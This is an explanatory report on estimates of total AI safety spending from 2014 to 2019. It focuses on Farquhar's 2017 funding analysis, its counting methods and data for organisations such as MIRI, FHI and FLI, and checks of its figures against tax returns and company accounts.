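# Estimates of total AI safety spending, 2014 to 2019

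## What the estimates tried to measure, and who was being counted

In the narrow sense used here, AI safety means work by people and organisations explicitly trying to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from advanced artificial intelligence. (An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) In 2014 two small institutes did almost all of this work. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some programme of this kind, according to Seb Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the best-documented estimate of the field's spending. Farquhar, who worked at the Global Priorities Project, a group that studied which problems most deserve attention, put that spending at $1.75m in 2014 and $6.56m in 2016.

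Farquhar and the others who estimated total AI safety spending in these years had to decide which groups belonged to the field, find out or guess what each one spent, and choose which year to count the spending in. Reasonable people made these choices differently.

### Why anyone wanted a total

Much of the demand for these estimates came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit in that movement, compares problems partly by how neglected they are, meaning how few people or dollars already go towards them. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so the millionth dollar spent on a problem should usually achieve more than the billionth.

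80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns this into arithmetic, by splitting the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

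The factors are scale, solvability and neglectedness, and total spending is used to calculate neglectedness. If a field spends $T$ dollars a year, one more dollar raises its resources by $100/T$ percent, so overstating the total by a factor of two halves the apparent value of a donation if the other factors are held fixed.

80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a logarithmic scale. A problem with $1m of direct annual spending gets 10 points, one with $10m gets 8, and one with $100m gets 6. The formula is $22 - 2\log_{10}T$, where $T$ is direct annual spending in dollars. Farquhar's total for 2014 gives a score of about 9.5, and his total for 2016 gives about 8.4. Spending nearly quadrupled, and the score fell by roughly one point. An error of a factor of two changes the score by only 0.6, so a rough total was good enough for this purpose.

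Spending estimates mattered more once 80,000 Hours changed its definition of solvability. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes the switch from a qualitative score to the percentage of a problem that doubling resources would solve. Working out the cost of that doubling requires an estimate of current spending. Robert Wiblin applied the method to AI in a 2017 profile for 80,000 Hours. He scored neglectedness at 8 out of 12, based on $10m of annual funding, and guessed that doubling the effort would cut the risk by around 1%. Together, these figures imply that a 1% reduction would cost about $10m a year. If the field had actually been spending $20m, the same guess about doubling would have implied that the reduction cost twice as much.

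Farquhar instead wanted to know the composition of the field, because people's impression of it shapes what they invest in next and where they leave gaps. He measured money because it is somewhat more objective and easier to assess than research output, though he granted that output or headcount may matter more. The interesting questions were about the split between technical research, strategy and outreach, so a correct total would not have been enough for his purpose.

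Some people wanted the number because it was embarrassingly small, and their point would hold despite almost any error in the estimate. Andrew Critch's *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI* compared about $9m a year in spending with a world economy of $75 trillion. In December 2017, Putanumonit's *Worried about AI*, a blogger's appeal to donors, used the same percentage and added that the amount was 3% of what Americans spend on Halloween costumes for their pets.

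### The organisations behind the totals

Critch, who had done research at one of the institutes concerned, got his $9m estimate by adding up the figures in a database he borrowed from Farquhar. He found $5m of technical research across 24 projects, with a median annual budget of $100,000, and $4m of related work, such as recruitment and qualitative studies, across 20 projects, with a median of $57,000. The implied averages are about $208,000 and $200,000, well above the medians. A few large budgets therefore account for much of the money, so errors in the smaller ones would affect the total less.

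The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the oldest of the large ones. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It does mathematical research on how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, and at the end of 2016 it had seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75m, by Farquhar's account. (The match with his total for the whole field in 2014 is a coincidence, though it gives a sense of the growth.)

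The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford, was founded in 2005 and has since closed. Nick Bostrom worked there on *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that brought AI safety to a wide audience. FHI is hard to count in estimates of AI safety spending because AI was only one of the large questions about humanity's future that it studied.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, matters to the totals mainly because it passed donated money on to others. In 2015 Elon Musk announced a $10m donation to FLI, which FLI then distributed to researchers elsewhere. Passing money through an intermediary that makes its own grants is called re-granting.

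The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened in 2016 at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. It started with $5.5m from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving and funded by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and made AI risk a priority in 2016.

A few safety researchers also worked at companies and company-like labs: DeepMind, which Google owned; Google Brain, another Google AI research group; and OpenAI, then a non-profit. Farquhar thought that DeepMind had three to four full-time equivalents at the end of 2016, most of them new, and that OpenAI and Google Brain probably had 0.5 to 1.5. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person working full time for a year, or several part-timers who add up to that. His numbers for DeepMind came from anecdotes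 about hiring, and the company had not confirmed them.

Estimating the total required a judgement about who counted as part of the field. Farquhar included organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, and estimated the share for groups that did this only part of the time. He left out near-term AI policy and mainstream computer scientists who worked on verification, control or transparency for other reasons. 80,000 Hours similarly scores only direct effort on a problem and ignores what neighbouring fields contribute by accident. Despite these exclusions, Critch called Farquhar's database "much more liberal" than his own idea of alignment research (research on making an AI system's goals match human intentions). The total would have been lower under Critch's definition, but he did not publish that version.

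### Spending, budgets and grants

These estimates include three kinds of figures that are easy to add together without noticing the difference. *Spending* is money used in the year the work was done. A *budget* is what an organisation plans to spend in a year. Actual spending may be lower if hiring goes badly, or higher if it goes unexpectedly well. A *grant* is money that a funder awards, often in one year for work over several.

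If a foundation announced a three-year, $3m grant to a university lab in the autumn of 2015, how much did AI safety spending rise that year?

- If the estimator books the whole grant in the year of the announcement (award-year counting), the answer is $3m, with nothing in the two years after.
- If the estimator spreads the grant evenly over its term, the answer is $1m, and the same again in each of the next two years.
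- If the estimator asks what the lab actually spent, the answer might be $100,000, because the university took months to release the money and the first postdoc started in the spring. The lab might then spend $1.2m in 2016, $1.3m in 2017 and the last $400,000 in a fourth year that nobody planned for.

Every version adds up to $3m, so the choice hardly matters over a decade, but over three or four years in a fast-growing field it can affect the estimates more than anything else. Musk's $10m is about three times what Farquhar believed the entire field spent in 2015, the year of the announcement. Counting by award year makes 2015 a boom year and may make 2016 look like a slump, even though the researchers who won FLI's grants were only starting work in 2016. Farquhar tried to count money when the work was done.

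Estimators can also build a total in two ways. A *recipient-side estimate* adds up what research groups spend. It measures spending close to the work itself and can include a company's safety team, even if the cost has to be guessed, but the estimator has to know that each group exists and how much of its effort to count. A *funder-side estimate* adds up what donors and foundations give. The records are better because large foundations publish their grants, but this method misses companies that pay their own researchers, and there are few records of small donations.

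On either route, re-granting can cause double counting, where the same money is included more than once. Musk's donation to FLI and FLI's grants to researchers are the same money recorded in two sets of accounts. Musk and Open Philanthropy also funded a strategy research centre called SAIRC through FLI. SAIRC was part of FHI, so a careless count could include its funding under the donors, FLI and FHI. Farquhar counted it only under FHI, and warned that he might have missed other cases.

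### What people knew before 2017

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015) surveyed the field for Open Philanthropy, which was then deciding whether to enter it. The report's table of five organisations gives financial figures for only two, because the other three were new. The figures are FHI's budget of about $1m for 2013 and MIRI's revenue of $1,237,557 for 2014, which Open Philanthropy did not add together.

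The FHI and MIRI figures would add up to about $2.2m, more than the $1.75m that Farquhar later gave for the same two institutes in 2014. The totals don't necessarily conflict. The FHI figure is the institute's whole budget for a different year, and FHI also studied other risks. The MIRI figure is the amount donors gave, which varies from year to year. MIRI raised slightly more in 2013, but only because of a single gift of about $525,000. Neither figure measures AI safety spending in 2014, and an estimate based on this table would have started about a quarter too high.

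The earliest published total seems to date from April 2016, when 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) put total funding for research on the risks from superintelligent machines at "well under $10 million a year". The announcement doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. Farquhar's figures for 2015 and 2016 both fall below that limit, but it is too loose to distinguish a field of $2m from one of $7m.

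Open Philanthropy was asking whether the field could use more money, which is harder to answer than how much it had. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on the question, argued that the amount of work was "well short of what it productively could be" and that some existing organisations had substantial room for more funding. But Karnofsky reported relatively few "shovel-ready" grants, ones his staff could investigate and recommend without spending much time. He expected senior staff time to be scarcer than money that year, and said it could be a long time before Open Philanthropy recommended large amounts of funding.

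FLI's first call for proposals suggested high demand for funding. It drew about 300 applications requesting nearly $100m in total, roughly ten times Musk's donation. But the total requested is a poor measure of capacity, because academics apply for many grants and a proposal is weak evidence of whether the applicant would otherwise work on the problem.

Donors who agreed that the field was small still disagreed about whether and where more money would help. Critch argued in *MIRI needs funding to scale with other AI safety programs* that new money elsewhere would be spent much less well unless MIRI grew too. In December 2016, a MIRI donor writing on Bayesian Investor Blog (2016) doubted that most of the newer organisations had explained enough of a strategy to justify optimism about their funding. Wiblin claimed in 2017 that technical research had a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers.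 If he was right, spending was low partly because there were too few people to pay, and a low total did not by itself show that the field needed more donations.

By autumn 2016, figures for how much funders had given were also available. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a repost of a philanthropy news article, put Open Philanthropy's giving on AI risk to date at around $7.5m, including a $5.5m grant to CHAI. That total is more than Farquhar's figure for spending across the whole field in 2016, but the two are consistent because CHAI had barely begun to hire and so had spent little of its grant.

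### The main estimates up to 2017

The estimates below are not all independent. Critch used Farquhar's database, and Wiblin's $3m for 2015 probably has the same origin as Farquhar's $3.28m because the figures are so close. Critch's post is undated, but it is probably from around February 2017, because it mentions an AI initiative at the MIT Media Lab that Farquhar described that month as just announced.

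| Author | Date | Years covered | Route | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, for Open Philanthropy | August 2015 | 2013 and 2014 | Recipient-side, two organisations | No total; FHI about $1m, MIRI $1.24m |
| 80,000 Hours | April 2016 | 2016 | No workings given | Well under $10m a year |
| Farquhar | February 2017 | 2014 to 2017 | Recipient-side | $1.75m, $3.28m, $6.56m; forecast of $10.5m for 2017 |
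| Critch | Undated, probably early 2017 | One year, not named | Recipient-side, from Farquhar's database | About $9m a year |
| Wiblin | 2017 | 2015 and 2017 | Probably Farquhar's data | $3m for 2015, $9m for 2017 |

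## How the 2017 funding analysis was built

Farquhar listed projects and found or guessed a dollar figure for each one for every year from 2014 to 2017, then sorted the projects by field and added up the columns. Eight people commented or helped him gather data. FLI paid for the research, according to the revised version from CEA, the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the same movement as 80,000 Hours. FLI's grants also make up about a third of his total for 2016.

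### Which projects counted

The list included a project if the people running it called it AI safety, or if others in the field told Farquhar it was AI safety work. When a group worked on AI safety only part of the time, he estimated that part from its mix of projects.

The analysis left out a lot of research that might turn out to matter, because many computer scientists work on verification (proving that a program meets its specification), control, auditing or transparency (making it possible to see why a system behaves as it does) for reasons unconnected with AI safety. Farquhar thought the relevance of this work was much harder to judge, and its budgets were harder to get.

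Under this rule, two projects on the same subject can be treated differently. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists $200,000 for André Platzer at Carnegie Mellon to speed up the verification of machines controlled by AI, and $100,813 for Alex Aiken at Stanford to verify mathematical properties of AI systems. Farquhar counted both. He would have left out similar work done on an ordinary government grant by someone with no link to the AI safety community. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure a community, and Farquhar claimed only that his data probably represented the people who thought of themselves as working on AI safety "moderately-well". His total is therefore not an estimate of the world's spending on research useful for safety.

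The boundary for policy work is less clear. Three of FLI's 37 grants do not appear in Farquhar's data: $116,974 for Peter Asaro to study the regulation of autonomous agents, $136,918 for Heather Roff's work on autonomous weapons, and $69,000 for Moshe Vardi's project on AI and the future of work. He did not explain these omissions, but his exclusion of near-term policy would cover all three. Yet he kept Michael Webb's $76,318 grant on the transition to an AI economy and Michael Wellman's $200,000 grant on AI threats to the financial system, which look at least as close to near-term policy. Adding the three missing grants would have raised the 2016 total by only about $0.12m.

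### Where the dollar figures came from

MIRI's spending was easy to estimate because MIRI published its budget. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2016) gave figures of $950,000 for 2014, $1.65m for 2015 and about $1.75m for 2016, and Farquhar used all three unchanged. The 2016 figure was still a budget, but MIRI had already cut it from $1.825m because it was taking on fewer researchers than planned. The appeal came out in September, so the figure was probably close to what MIRI would spend that year. For 2017, MIRI expected to need between $2m and $2.2m, and Farquhar used the lower figure.

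He based his FHI estimates on a conversation. He put its AI work at $0.8m in both 2014 and 2015 and $0.7m in 2016, excluding SAIRC, the strategy research centre within FHI. FHI also studied other risks, so these amounts are presumably shares of a larger budget, but he gave only the amounts, so outsiders can't check what fraction of FHI's work he counted as AI.

SAIRC had a $1.5m award from FLI. Farquhar entered $0.13m for 2015 and $0.50m for each of the next two years. These figures match an even spread of the award over three years from October 2015.

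For some part-time groups, Farquhar seems to have counted only the money they had received for AI work. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, spent $920,000 in 2015, none of which he counted. For 2016 he counted about $40,000, which matches the first part of a $111,757 FLI grant to teach those skills to AI researchers. His figure for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank, also matches the first part of a $100,000 FLI grant to its director, Seth Baum.

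The slices come from a schedule that he applied to the FLI grantees. FLI planned to support its 37 teams for up to three years, and expected most of the research to start by September 2015, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Rather than ask each team what it had spent, Farquhar assumed that every team spent its grant like this:

- nothing in 2015
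- 37% in 2016
- 31% in 2017
- the remaining 32% later

SAIRC was an exception, as its $0.13m for 2015 shows. Farquhar took the percentages from "aggregate data" and lagged them slightly, because university bureaucracies usually take several months to pass money on.

He didn't say what the aggregate data were, but the 37% looks like the share of the grants that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid out in 2015, moved to the following year. FLI's accounts show that it spent $2.9m in 2015, 89% of it on these research grants, mostly as first instalments. That is about $2.6m, or 37% of the roughly $7m it had awarded. MIRI's payments also fit this reading. MIRI expected a last FLI instalment of $80,000 in 2017, exactly 32% of its $250,000 research grant, and the schedule has the last 32% being spent after 2017. If this is right, the "slight" lag was a whole calendar year, which seems long for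 projects that mostly expected to start by September 2015.

Companies do not publish accounts for their safety teams, so Farquhar estimated their spending from staff time. He talked to some of the researchers and to people outside the companies to judge roughly how much of each person's time went to AI safety. He then multiplied by an assumed cost of $300,000 per full-time researcher, which was meant to cover pay, overheads and computing. He described the whole procedure as very rough.

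Grouping the 2016 figures by where they came from shows how much each method mattered:

| Where the figure came from | 2016 ($m) |
|---|---:|
| FLI money other than SAIRC's, mostly grants on the fixed schedule | 1.89 |
| MIRI's published budget | 1.75 |
| Company researchers at $300,000 each | 1.60 |
| FHI, from a conversation | 0.70 |
| SAIRC's award, spread evenly | 0.50 |
| New centres and groups, mostly guesswork | 0.12 |
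| Total | 6.56 |

Only about a quarter of the total comes from a budget that an organisation had published for that year. Slightly more than a quarter comes from a schedule that can't be right for every grant, and nearly a quarter comes from an assumed cost per person. Farquhar's entries also list MIRI's $250,000 FLI grant separately from MIRI's budget, which may already have included it.

### Two entries worked through

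Vincent Conitzer's team at Duke University planned to combine computer science, philosophy and psychology to build a system that could make plausible moral judgements. It would have to weigh things like rights, promises and family roles as well as consequences. The award was $200,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence*. Under the schedule it turns into yearly spending as follows:

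| Year | Calculation | Spending | In Farquhar's data |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2015 | 0% of $200,000 | $0 | $0.00m |
| 2016 | 37% of $200,000 | $74,000 | $0.07m |
| 2017 | 31% of $200,000 | $62,000 | $0.06m |
| Later | 32% of $200,000 | $64,000 | Outside the period |

The Duke grant therefore adds about $0.14m to the totals up to 2017, which exclude its last $64,000. If Duke hired a researcher early, or spent nothing until 2017, its yearly figures would be wrong. Farquhar acknowledged that the schedule would not fit individual grants. Early and late spending should partly cancel out across more than 30 grants, but he noted that the split between fields in a given year could still be slightly wrong.

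The DeepMind figure takes more interpretation. Farquhar put the company's safety spending at $0.4m in 2015, $1.0m in 2016 and $1.5m in 2017. Dividing by his cost per researcher turns the 2016 figure back into people:

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{300{,}000} \approx 3.3\ \text{FTE}$$

The same division gives about 1.3 FTE for 2015 and 5 for 2017. The 3.3 FTE for 2016 is well within Farquhar's estimate of the team's size at the end of that year, but most of those people had only just joined. Unless they were unusually expensive to hire, $1.0m looks more like the yearly cost of DeepMind's December team than what DeepMind spent on the team in 2016.

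He calculated his other company figures the same way, but with fewer people. Google Brain's $0.15m represents half a researcher, and OpenAI's $0.45m represents one and a half, which he guessed might be one person working full time and another working half time. By his count, the three companies together had about 5.3 researchers in 2016, so a mistake about one person changes the industry figure by nearly a fifth.

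### Spending by field

Farquhar sorted the FLI grants into fields by reading their abstracts, and other projects by looking at their websites. Technical AI safety covers research on how to make the systems themselves safe. AI strategy is roughly the study of how AI might develop and what people and institutions should do about it. Some projects could fit either field. For example, he put a $200,000 Harvard grant for "mechanism design for AI architectures" under strategy, though it could easily count as technical work. (Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested agents to a good collective result.) He expected some mistakes of this kind but thought he had classified the large amounts correctly.

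The CEA version has these results, in millions of dollars. Ethics and outreach share one row here because their published labels are doubtful.

| Field | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical, academic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical, industry | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical, non-profit | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| *All technical AI safety* | *0.95* | *2.35* | *4.66* | *5.66* |
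| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics and outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| Rationality | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | To be determined |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

The rationality row consists of CFAR. Farquhar had no figure for its 2017 spending and left the cell open, although the missing $0.03m in that column matches the second part of CFAR's FLI grant. He also warned that CFAR might account for more than 10% of all AI safety spending in 2017. He included an assumed $1m for CFAR in his pie charts but not in the table. This explains most of the gap between the table's $9.09m and the $10.5m forecast he gave alongside the charts, but leaves about $0.4m unexplained.

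Farquhar concluded that non-technical funding had not kept up with the field. He suspected that a path into strategy or policy work was harder to specify than one into technical research, and suggested that a PhD or master's programme might help. He worried that the shortage would leave gaps in communication between research teams and in guidance for policy-makers.

The numbers support him less than his wording suggests. Non-technical work fell from 46% of spending in 2014 to 28% in 2015, but this was a single large change in a very small field, as MIRI grew and companies entered while FHI did not grow. The share was 29% in 2016 because non-technical spending doubled along with everything else, and he forecast that it would rise to 38% in 2017. Someone looking for a neglected area in early 2017 could still have argued that strategy needed more people, but would have needed a better argument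 than the trend over these four years.

### What drove the growth

The 2014 total includes only two figures, MIRI's $0.95m and FHI's $0.80m. MIRI followed a focused technical programme with little emphasis on deep learning, the neural-network approach that already dominated much of AI. FHI mostly worked on macrostrategy, its term for big-picture questions about humanity's long-run future.

Spending rose by $1.53m in 2015. Farquhar attributed most of this to growth at MIRI and the first safety work at companies, each of which contributed $0.70m in his data. The remaining $0.13m was SAIRC. MIRI's increase is more reliable because it comes from its own budget figures, while the companies' $0.70m is an estimate of the cost of about 2.3 people's time. FLI also announced its grants that year, but under the schedule only SAIRC added to 2015 spending.

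In 2016 the total doubled again, from $3.28m to $6.56m. Farquhar said FLI's grants had triggered growth in smaller technical projects, and that DeepMind and possibly OpenAI had invested more. Excluding SAIRC, FLI money accounts for about $1.9m of the $3.28m increase, and companies account for $0.9m. SAIRC added $0.37m as it moved from a few months of spending to a full year. MIRI, which had driven much of the previous year's growth, added only $0.1m to its budget.

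The growth of academic research is even more concentrated. Spending went from nothing to $1.22m in a single year, and FLI grants made up all of that except $0.05m, which was a guess for CHAI. So the field's sudden appearance mostly reflected one donor programme and its schedule. The researchers were spread over many universities, but if FLI had not renewed its funding, most of the spending in this row could have disappeared just as quickly.

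Farquhar also wrote that AI strategy budgets grew more slowly in 2016, by about 20%, although his table shows them growing by about 60%.

### The forecast for 2017

Farquhar called his 2017 data "a very loose guess". More than half of the forecast's $2.53m increase comes from three university programmes that had large gifts but had hardly begun to spend them. He estimated that each would spend $0.50m that year, but he had to guess how fast they would hire and had not checked the guesses with the centres.

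CHAI had the clearest grant. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) gives the amount as $5,555,550 over five years, an average of $1.11m a year. Farquhar assumed that CHAI would spend a bit less than half that average in its first full year, which seems sensible because it still had to recruit most of its staff.

Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, reported that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge had just over $15m for ten years. That is about $1.5m a year for work on both the long-term opportunities and the challenges of AI. Farquhar counted only a programme on value alignment and policy, so his figure of $0.50m had to allow for both slow hiring and the fact that only part of the centre's work was relevant.

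The least certain figure was the half a million dollars for Carnegie Mellon. The law firm K&L Gates had given the university $10m for an endowment, a fund that an institution invests to provide income for decades. The figure is 5% of the gift, about what a university might draw from an endowment in a year. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Receives $10 Million From K&L Gates To Study Ethical Issues* (2016) describes professorships, doctoral fellowships, a scholarship fund and a conference every two years, but it is about the ethics and policy of AI and other computing technologies in general. It is hard to see why this should count under a rule that excludes near-term policy, and Farquhar had few details of the programme.

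He also expected FHI's work outside SAIRC to grow from $0.7m to $1.3m, and DeepMind's team to add another $0.5m. Companies had made no public commitments to expand their safety teams. Spending from the existing FLI grants would fall by about $0.3m, because 31% of each grant was scheduled to go out in 2017, down from 37% in 2016.

The forecast could also have been too low. It left out the next round of FLI grants and a centre that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was planning. FLI had said in 2015 that it would put the remaining $4m of the Musk-backed programme into whichever areas looked most promising. More grants were therefore likely, but nobody yet knew when the recipients would spend them.

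Farquhar did not estimate a figure for 2018. The FLI grants and some of FHI's funding would end that year, and he saw a possible "funding cliff" if nothing replaced them. He didn't think donors should save their money in response, because new funding might well appear and passing up a good opportunity with a deadline would probably be a mistake.

### Company pay and the amount of work

Several important researchers had moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. Farquhar's method counts each move as an increase in total spending, even if the researcher keeps doing the same work. In his data, a researcher who left a lightly funded position at a non-profit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much. He therefore warned that the growth in company spending might overstate the growth of the field.

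The FLI grants show how this can happen. Paul Christiano had a $50,000 grant at Berkeley to study how AI systems could act in the way a human overseer would have wanted, and it appears in the 2016 total as $18,500. One full-time researcher at OpenAI appears as $300,000, about 16 times as much. Part of this difference is an artefact, because a small grant may pay for only a fraction of someone's time, while a university pays for the rest with money that Farquhar didn't count.

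He thought the problem was especially serious when comparing companies with non-profits like MIRI, but his own figures suggest the opposite. MIRI had seven technical research staff and a budget of $1.75m, or $250,000 per researcher. It hoped eventually to employ 13 to 17 on $3m to $4m a year, or roughly $230,000 each. These sums include administration and other running costs, as does the $300,000. If a researcher had left MIRI for DeepMind, the total would have risen by perhaps $50,000, assuming that MIRI's budget fell by the average cost of a researcher.

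So the distortion is large for people who came from small grants or cheap university posts, and modest for people who came from MIRI. Farquhar did not say how many people were in each group. He allowed that the higher spending might have bought something, writing that a researcher at DeepMind could conceivably be ten times more valuable than the same researcher elsewhere.

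## Checking the 2017 figures against their own data and outside records

Farquhar also published the row-by-row data behind his table, so anyone can redo the addition. The sums below are this report's own calculations from a stored copy of that sheet, and the sheet may have been edited since 2017.

### Adding up the 45 rows

For 2014, the only nonzero rows are MIRI's $0.95m and FHI's $0.80m, which add up to $1.75m. For 2015, they are MIRI's $1.65m, FHI's $0.80m, the companies' $0.70m and SAIRC's $0.13m, which add up to $3.28m. Both sums match the published totals exactly.

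For 2016, adding the rows field by field gives

$$1.21 + 1.60 + 1.84 + 1.50 + 0.17 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 6.54$$

in the order of the table below, where all amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Field | Rows | 2016, re-added | 2016, published | 2017, re-added | 2017, published |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical, academic | 21 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.49 | 1.48 |
| Technical, industry | 3 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
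| Technical, non-profit | 2 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 10 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 4 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 4 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 1.10 |
| Rationality | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 | To be determined |
| Total | 45 | 6.54 | 6.56 | 10.07 | 9.09 |

The missing $0.02m in 2016 is almost certainly due to rounding. The sheet gives amounts to the nearest $10,000, and about 35 of the 2016 entries are small portions of FLI grants. At least four of those grants were worth $200,000 each. Under Farquhar's schedule, each contributes $74,000 but appears as $0.07m, which accounts for $16,000 of the gap. The close match also suggests that the entries for 2014 to 2016 have changed little since he published them.

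### Where the table, the charts and the text disagree

The ethics and outreach labels in the published table look swapped. In the table, outreach spending was set to grow more than sixfold in 2017, from $0.17m to $1.10m. In the sheet, that growth is in ethics, nearly all of it from the two half-million-dollar guesses for the Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon programmes, and outreach falls slightly. The text fits the sheet better. Farquhar wrote that there was little focused outreach work and that organisations were "stepping carefully" to avoid framing the issues badly. He suggested that someone might fill this gap over the next year or two, which would be odd advice if outreach spending were already growing that fast. The swap doesn't affect the totals.

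The sheet's $10.07m for 2017 includes the assumed $1m for CFAR and is still about $0.4m below the chart's $10.5m. Perhaps Farquhar made the chart from an earlier version of the data.

Farquhar's change in how he counted CFAR is a bigger problem for calculating a growth rate. In 2016 he counted only the slice of its FLI grant, but in the 2017 chart he counted its whole assumed budget. Part of the 60% growth from $6.56m to $10.5m therefore comes from the change in what he counted. The table's $9.09m, which excludes the assumed $1m, gives growth of 39%.

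In the table, strategy budgets grew by 61% in 2016, but the version of 1 February 2017 gives the growth as "about 20%", as does Farquhar's guest post of 20 February for AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI. SAIRC accounts for $0.37m of the increase in the table and small FLI grants for about $0.28m, while the budget for FHI's other work fell by $0.10m.

Two other calculations come closer to 20%. Strategy spending grew by 16% in the previous year, from $0.80m to $0.93m, so he may have used the wrong pair of columns. Or he may have been thinking of SAIRC at its full yearly rate. SAIRC existed for only the last three months of 2015, and entering it at $0.50m for that year gives growth of 15% in 2016. The second calculation arguably describes what happened better, since going from three months of funding to twelve isn't much of an expansion. Either way, strategy grew more slowly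 than the field as a whole, which doubled.

The last mismatch is in the number of organisations. Farquhar writes that more than 50 had AI safety programmes in 2016, but the sheet names 33, or 29 if FHI, SAIRC, CHAI and the Leverhulme Centre are counted as part of their universities. Counting every row as a separate organisation gives only 45, and Critch found 44 projects in the version of the database he borrowed. If 17 organisations were missing and each spent $50,000, about the average for an FLI grant in the 2016 column, the total would be $0.85m too low. It seems more likely that the 50 was a rough count.

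### MIRI's tax returns

The rows could still be wrong even if they add up correctly. MIRI's is the easiest to check because American non-profits have to file a public tax return, Form 990, that states their total expenses for the year. The news organisation ProPublica has MIRI's figures in its database of these returns, on the page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

| Year | Farquhar's figure | Expenses on the tax return | Difference |
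|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2014 | $950,000 | $947,787 | −0.2% |
| 2015 | $1,650,000 | $1,652,563 | +0.2% |
| 2016 | $1,750,000 | $1,764,736 | +0.8% |

The first two rows are a weak test, because those years were over when MIRI released the numbers, and it presumably took them from its own books. The 2016 figure was still a budget, with more than three months of the year left, and MIRI's actual spending came within $15,000 of it. The 2017 forecast was about 6% too low.

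Outside accountants also looked at these accounts. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an accountant's review for each of 2014 and 2015 and a full audit for 2016. (A review is a lighter check than an audit, based mostly on questions and comparisons.)

So more than half of Farquhar's total for 2014, half for 2015 and about a quarter for 2016 is reliable. But the return covers everything MIRI spent, so the sheet's separate rows for MIRI's FLI grants probably double-count about $0.1m in 2016.

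FHI's figure cannot be checked this way, because FHI was part of a university and did not file its own return. If its total budget in 2014 was still near the $1m that GiveWell reported for 2013, Farquhar counted about four-fifths of it ($0.80m) as AI safety spending. That seems high for an institute that also studied other risks, though FHI may well have been unusually focused on AI that year, when *Superintelligence* came out.

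### What a company researcher cost

Farquhar assumed that each researcher cost $300,000, including overheads and computing. Later evidence about 2016 suggests that this was too low for DeepMind and about right for OpenAI.

As a private company in Britain, DeepMind had to publish accounts. Its staff costs for 2016 were $138m for 400 employees, or $345,000 each, according to Gulf News' *Tech companies go for broke on AI talent*. This already exceeds Farquhar's figure, and it excludes a separate fee of £41.1m for things like property and running the computer systems. According to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*, the staff costs of £104.7m included payroll, travel, office hardware and software, and presumably stock. Adding the fee to the staff costs, at the exchange rate Quartz used, gives about $191m, or $477,000 per employee.

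Employing a researcher at DeepMind for a full year could have cost even more. The company was growing fast, so its average headcount over the year was probably below 400, and the average cost per person includes support staff, who presumably earned less than researchers. But a small safety team may have used much less computing than DeepMind's larger projects.

OpenAI was a non-profit, so its tax return is public too. Headlines focused on its star researchers. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* shows that in 2016 the research director, Ilya Sutskever, earned $1.9m and Ian Goodfellow, a research scientist, earned $808,243. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million* notes that Goodfellow was there for only part of the year. Their combined pay was 39% of OpenAI's staff spending that year, so it is a poor guide to what a typical researcher earned.

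The same return gives an upper limit on the pay of staff it doesn't name. Form 990 requires a non-profit to name its officers and key employees, and its five best-paid other staff. The fifth at OpenAI in 2016 was Diederik Kingma, who was paid $172,917. Any safety researcher who wasn't named therefore earned no more than that from OpenAI that year, though some may have joined partway through it.

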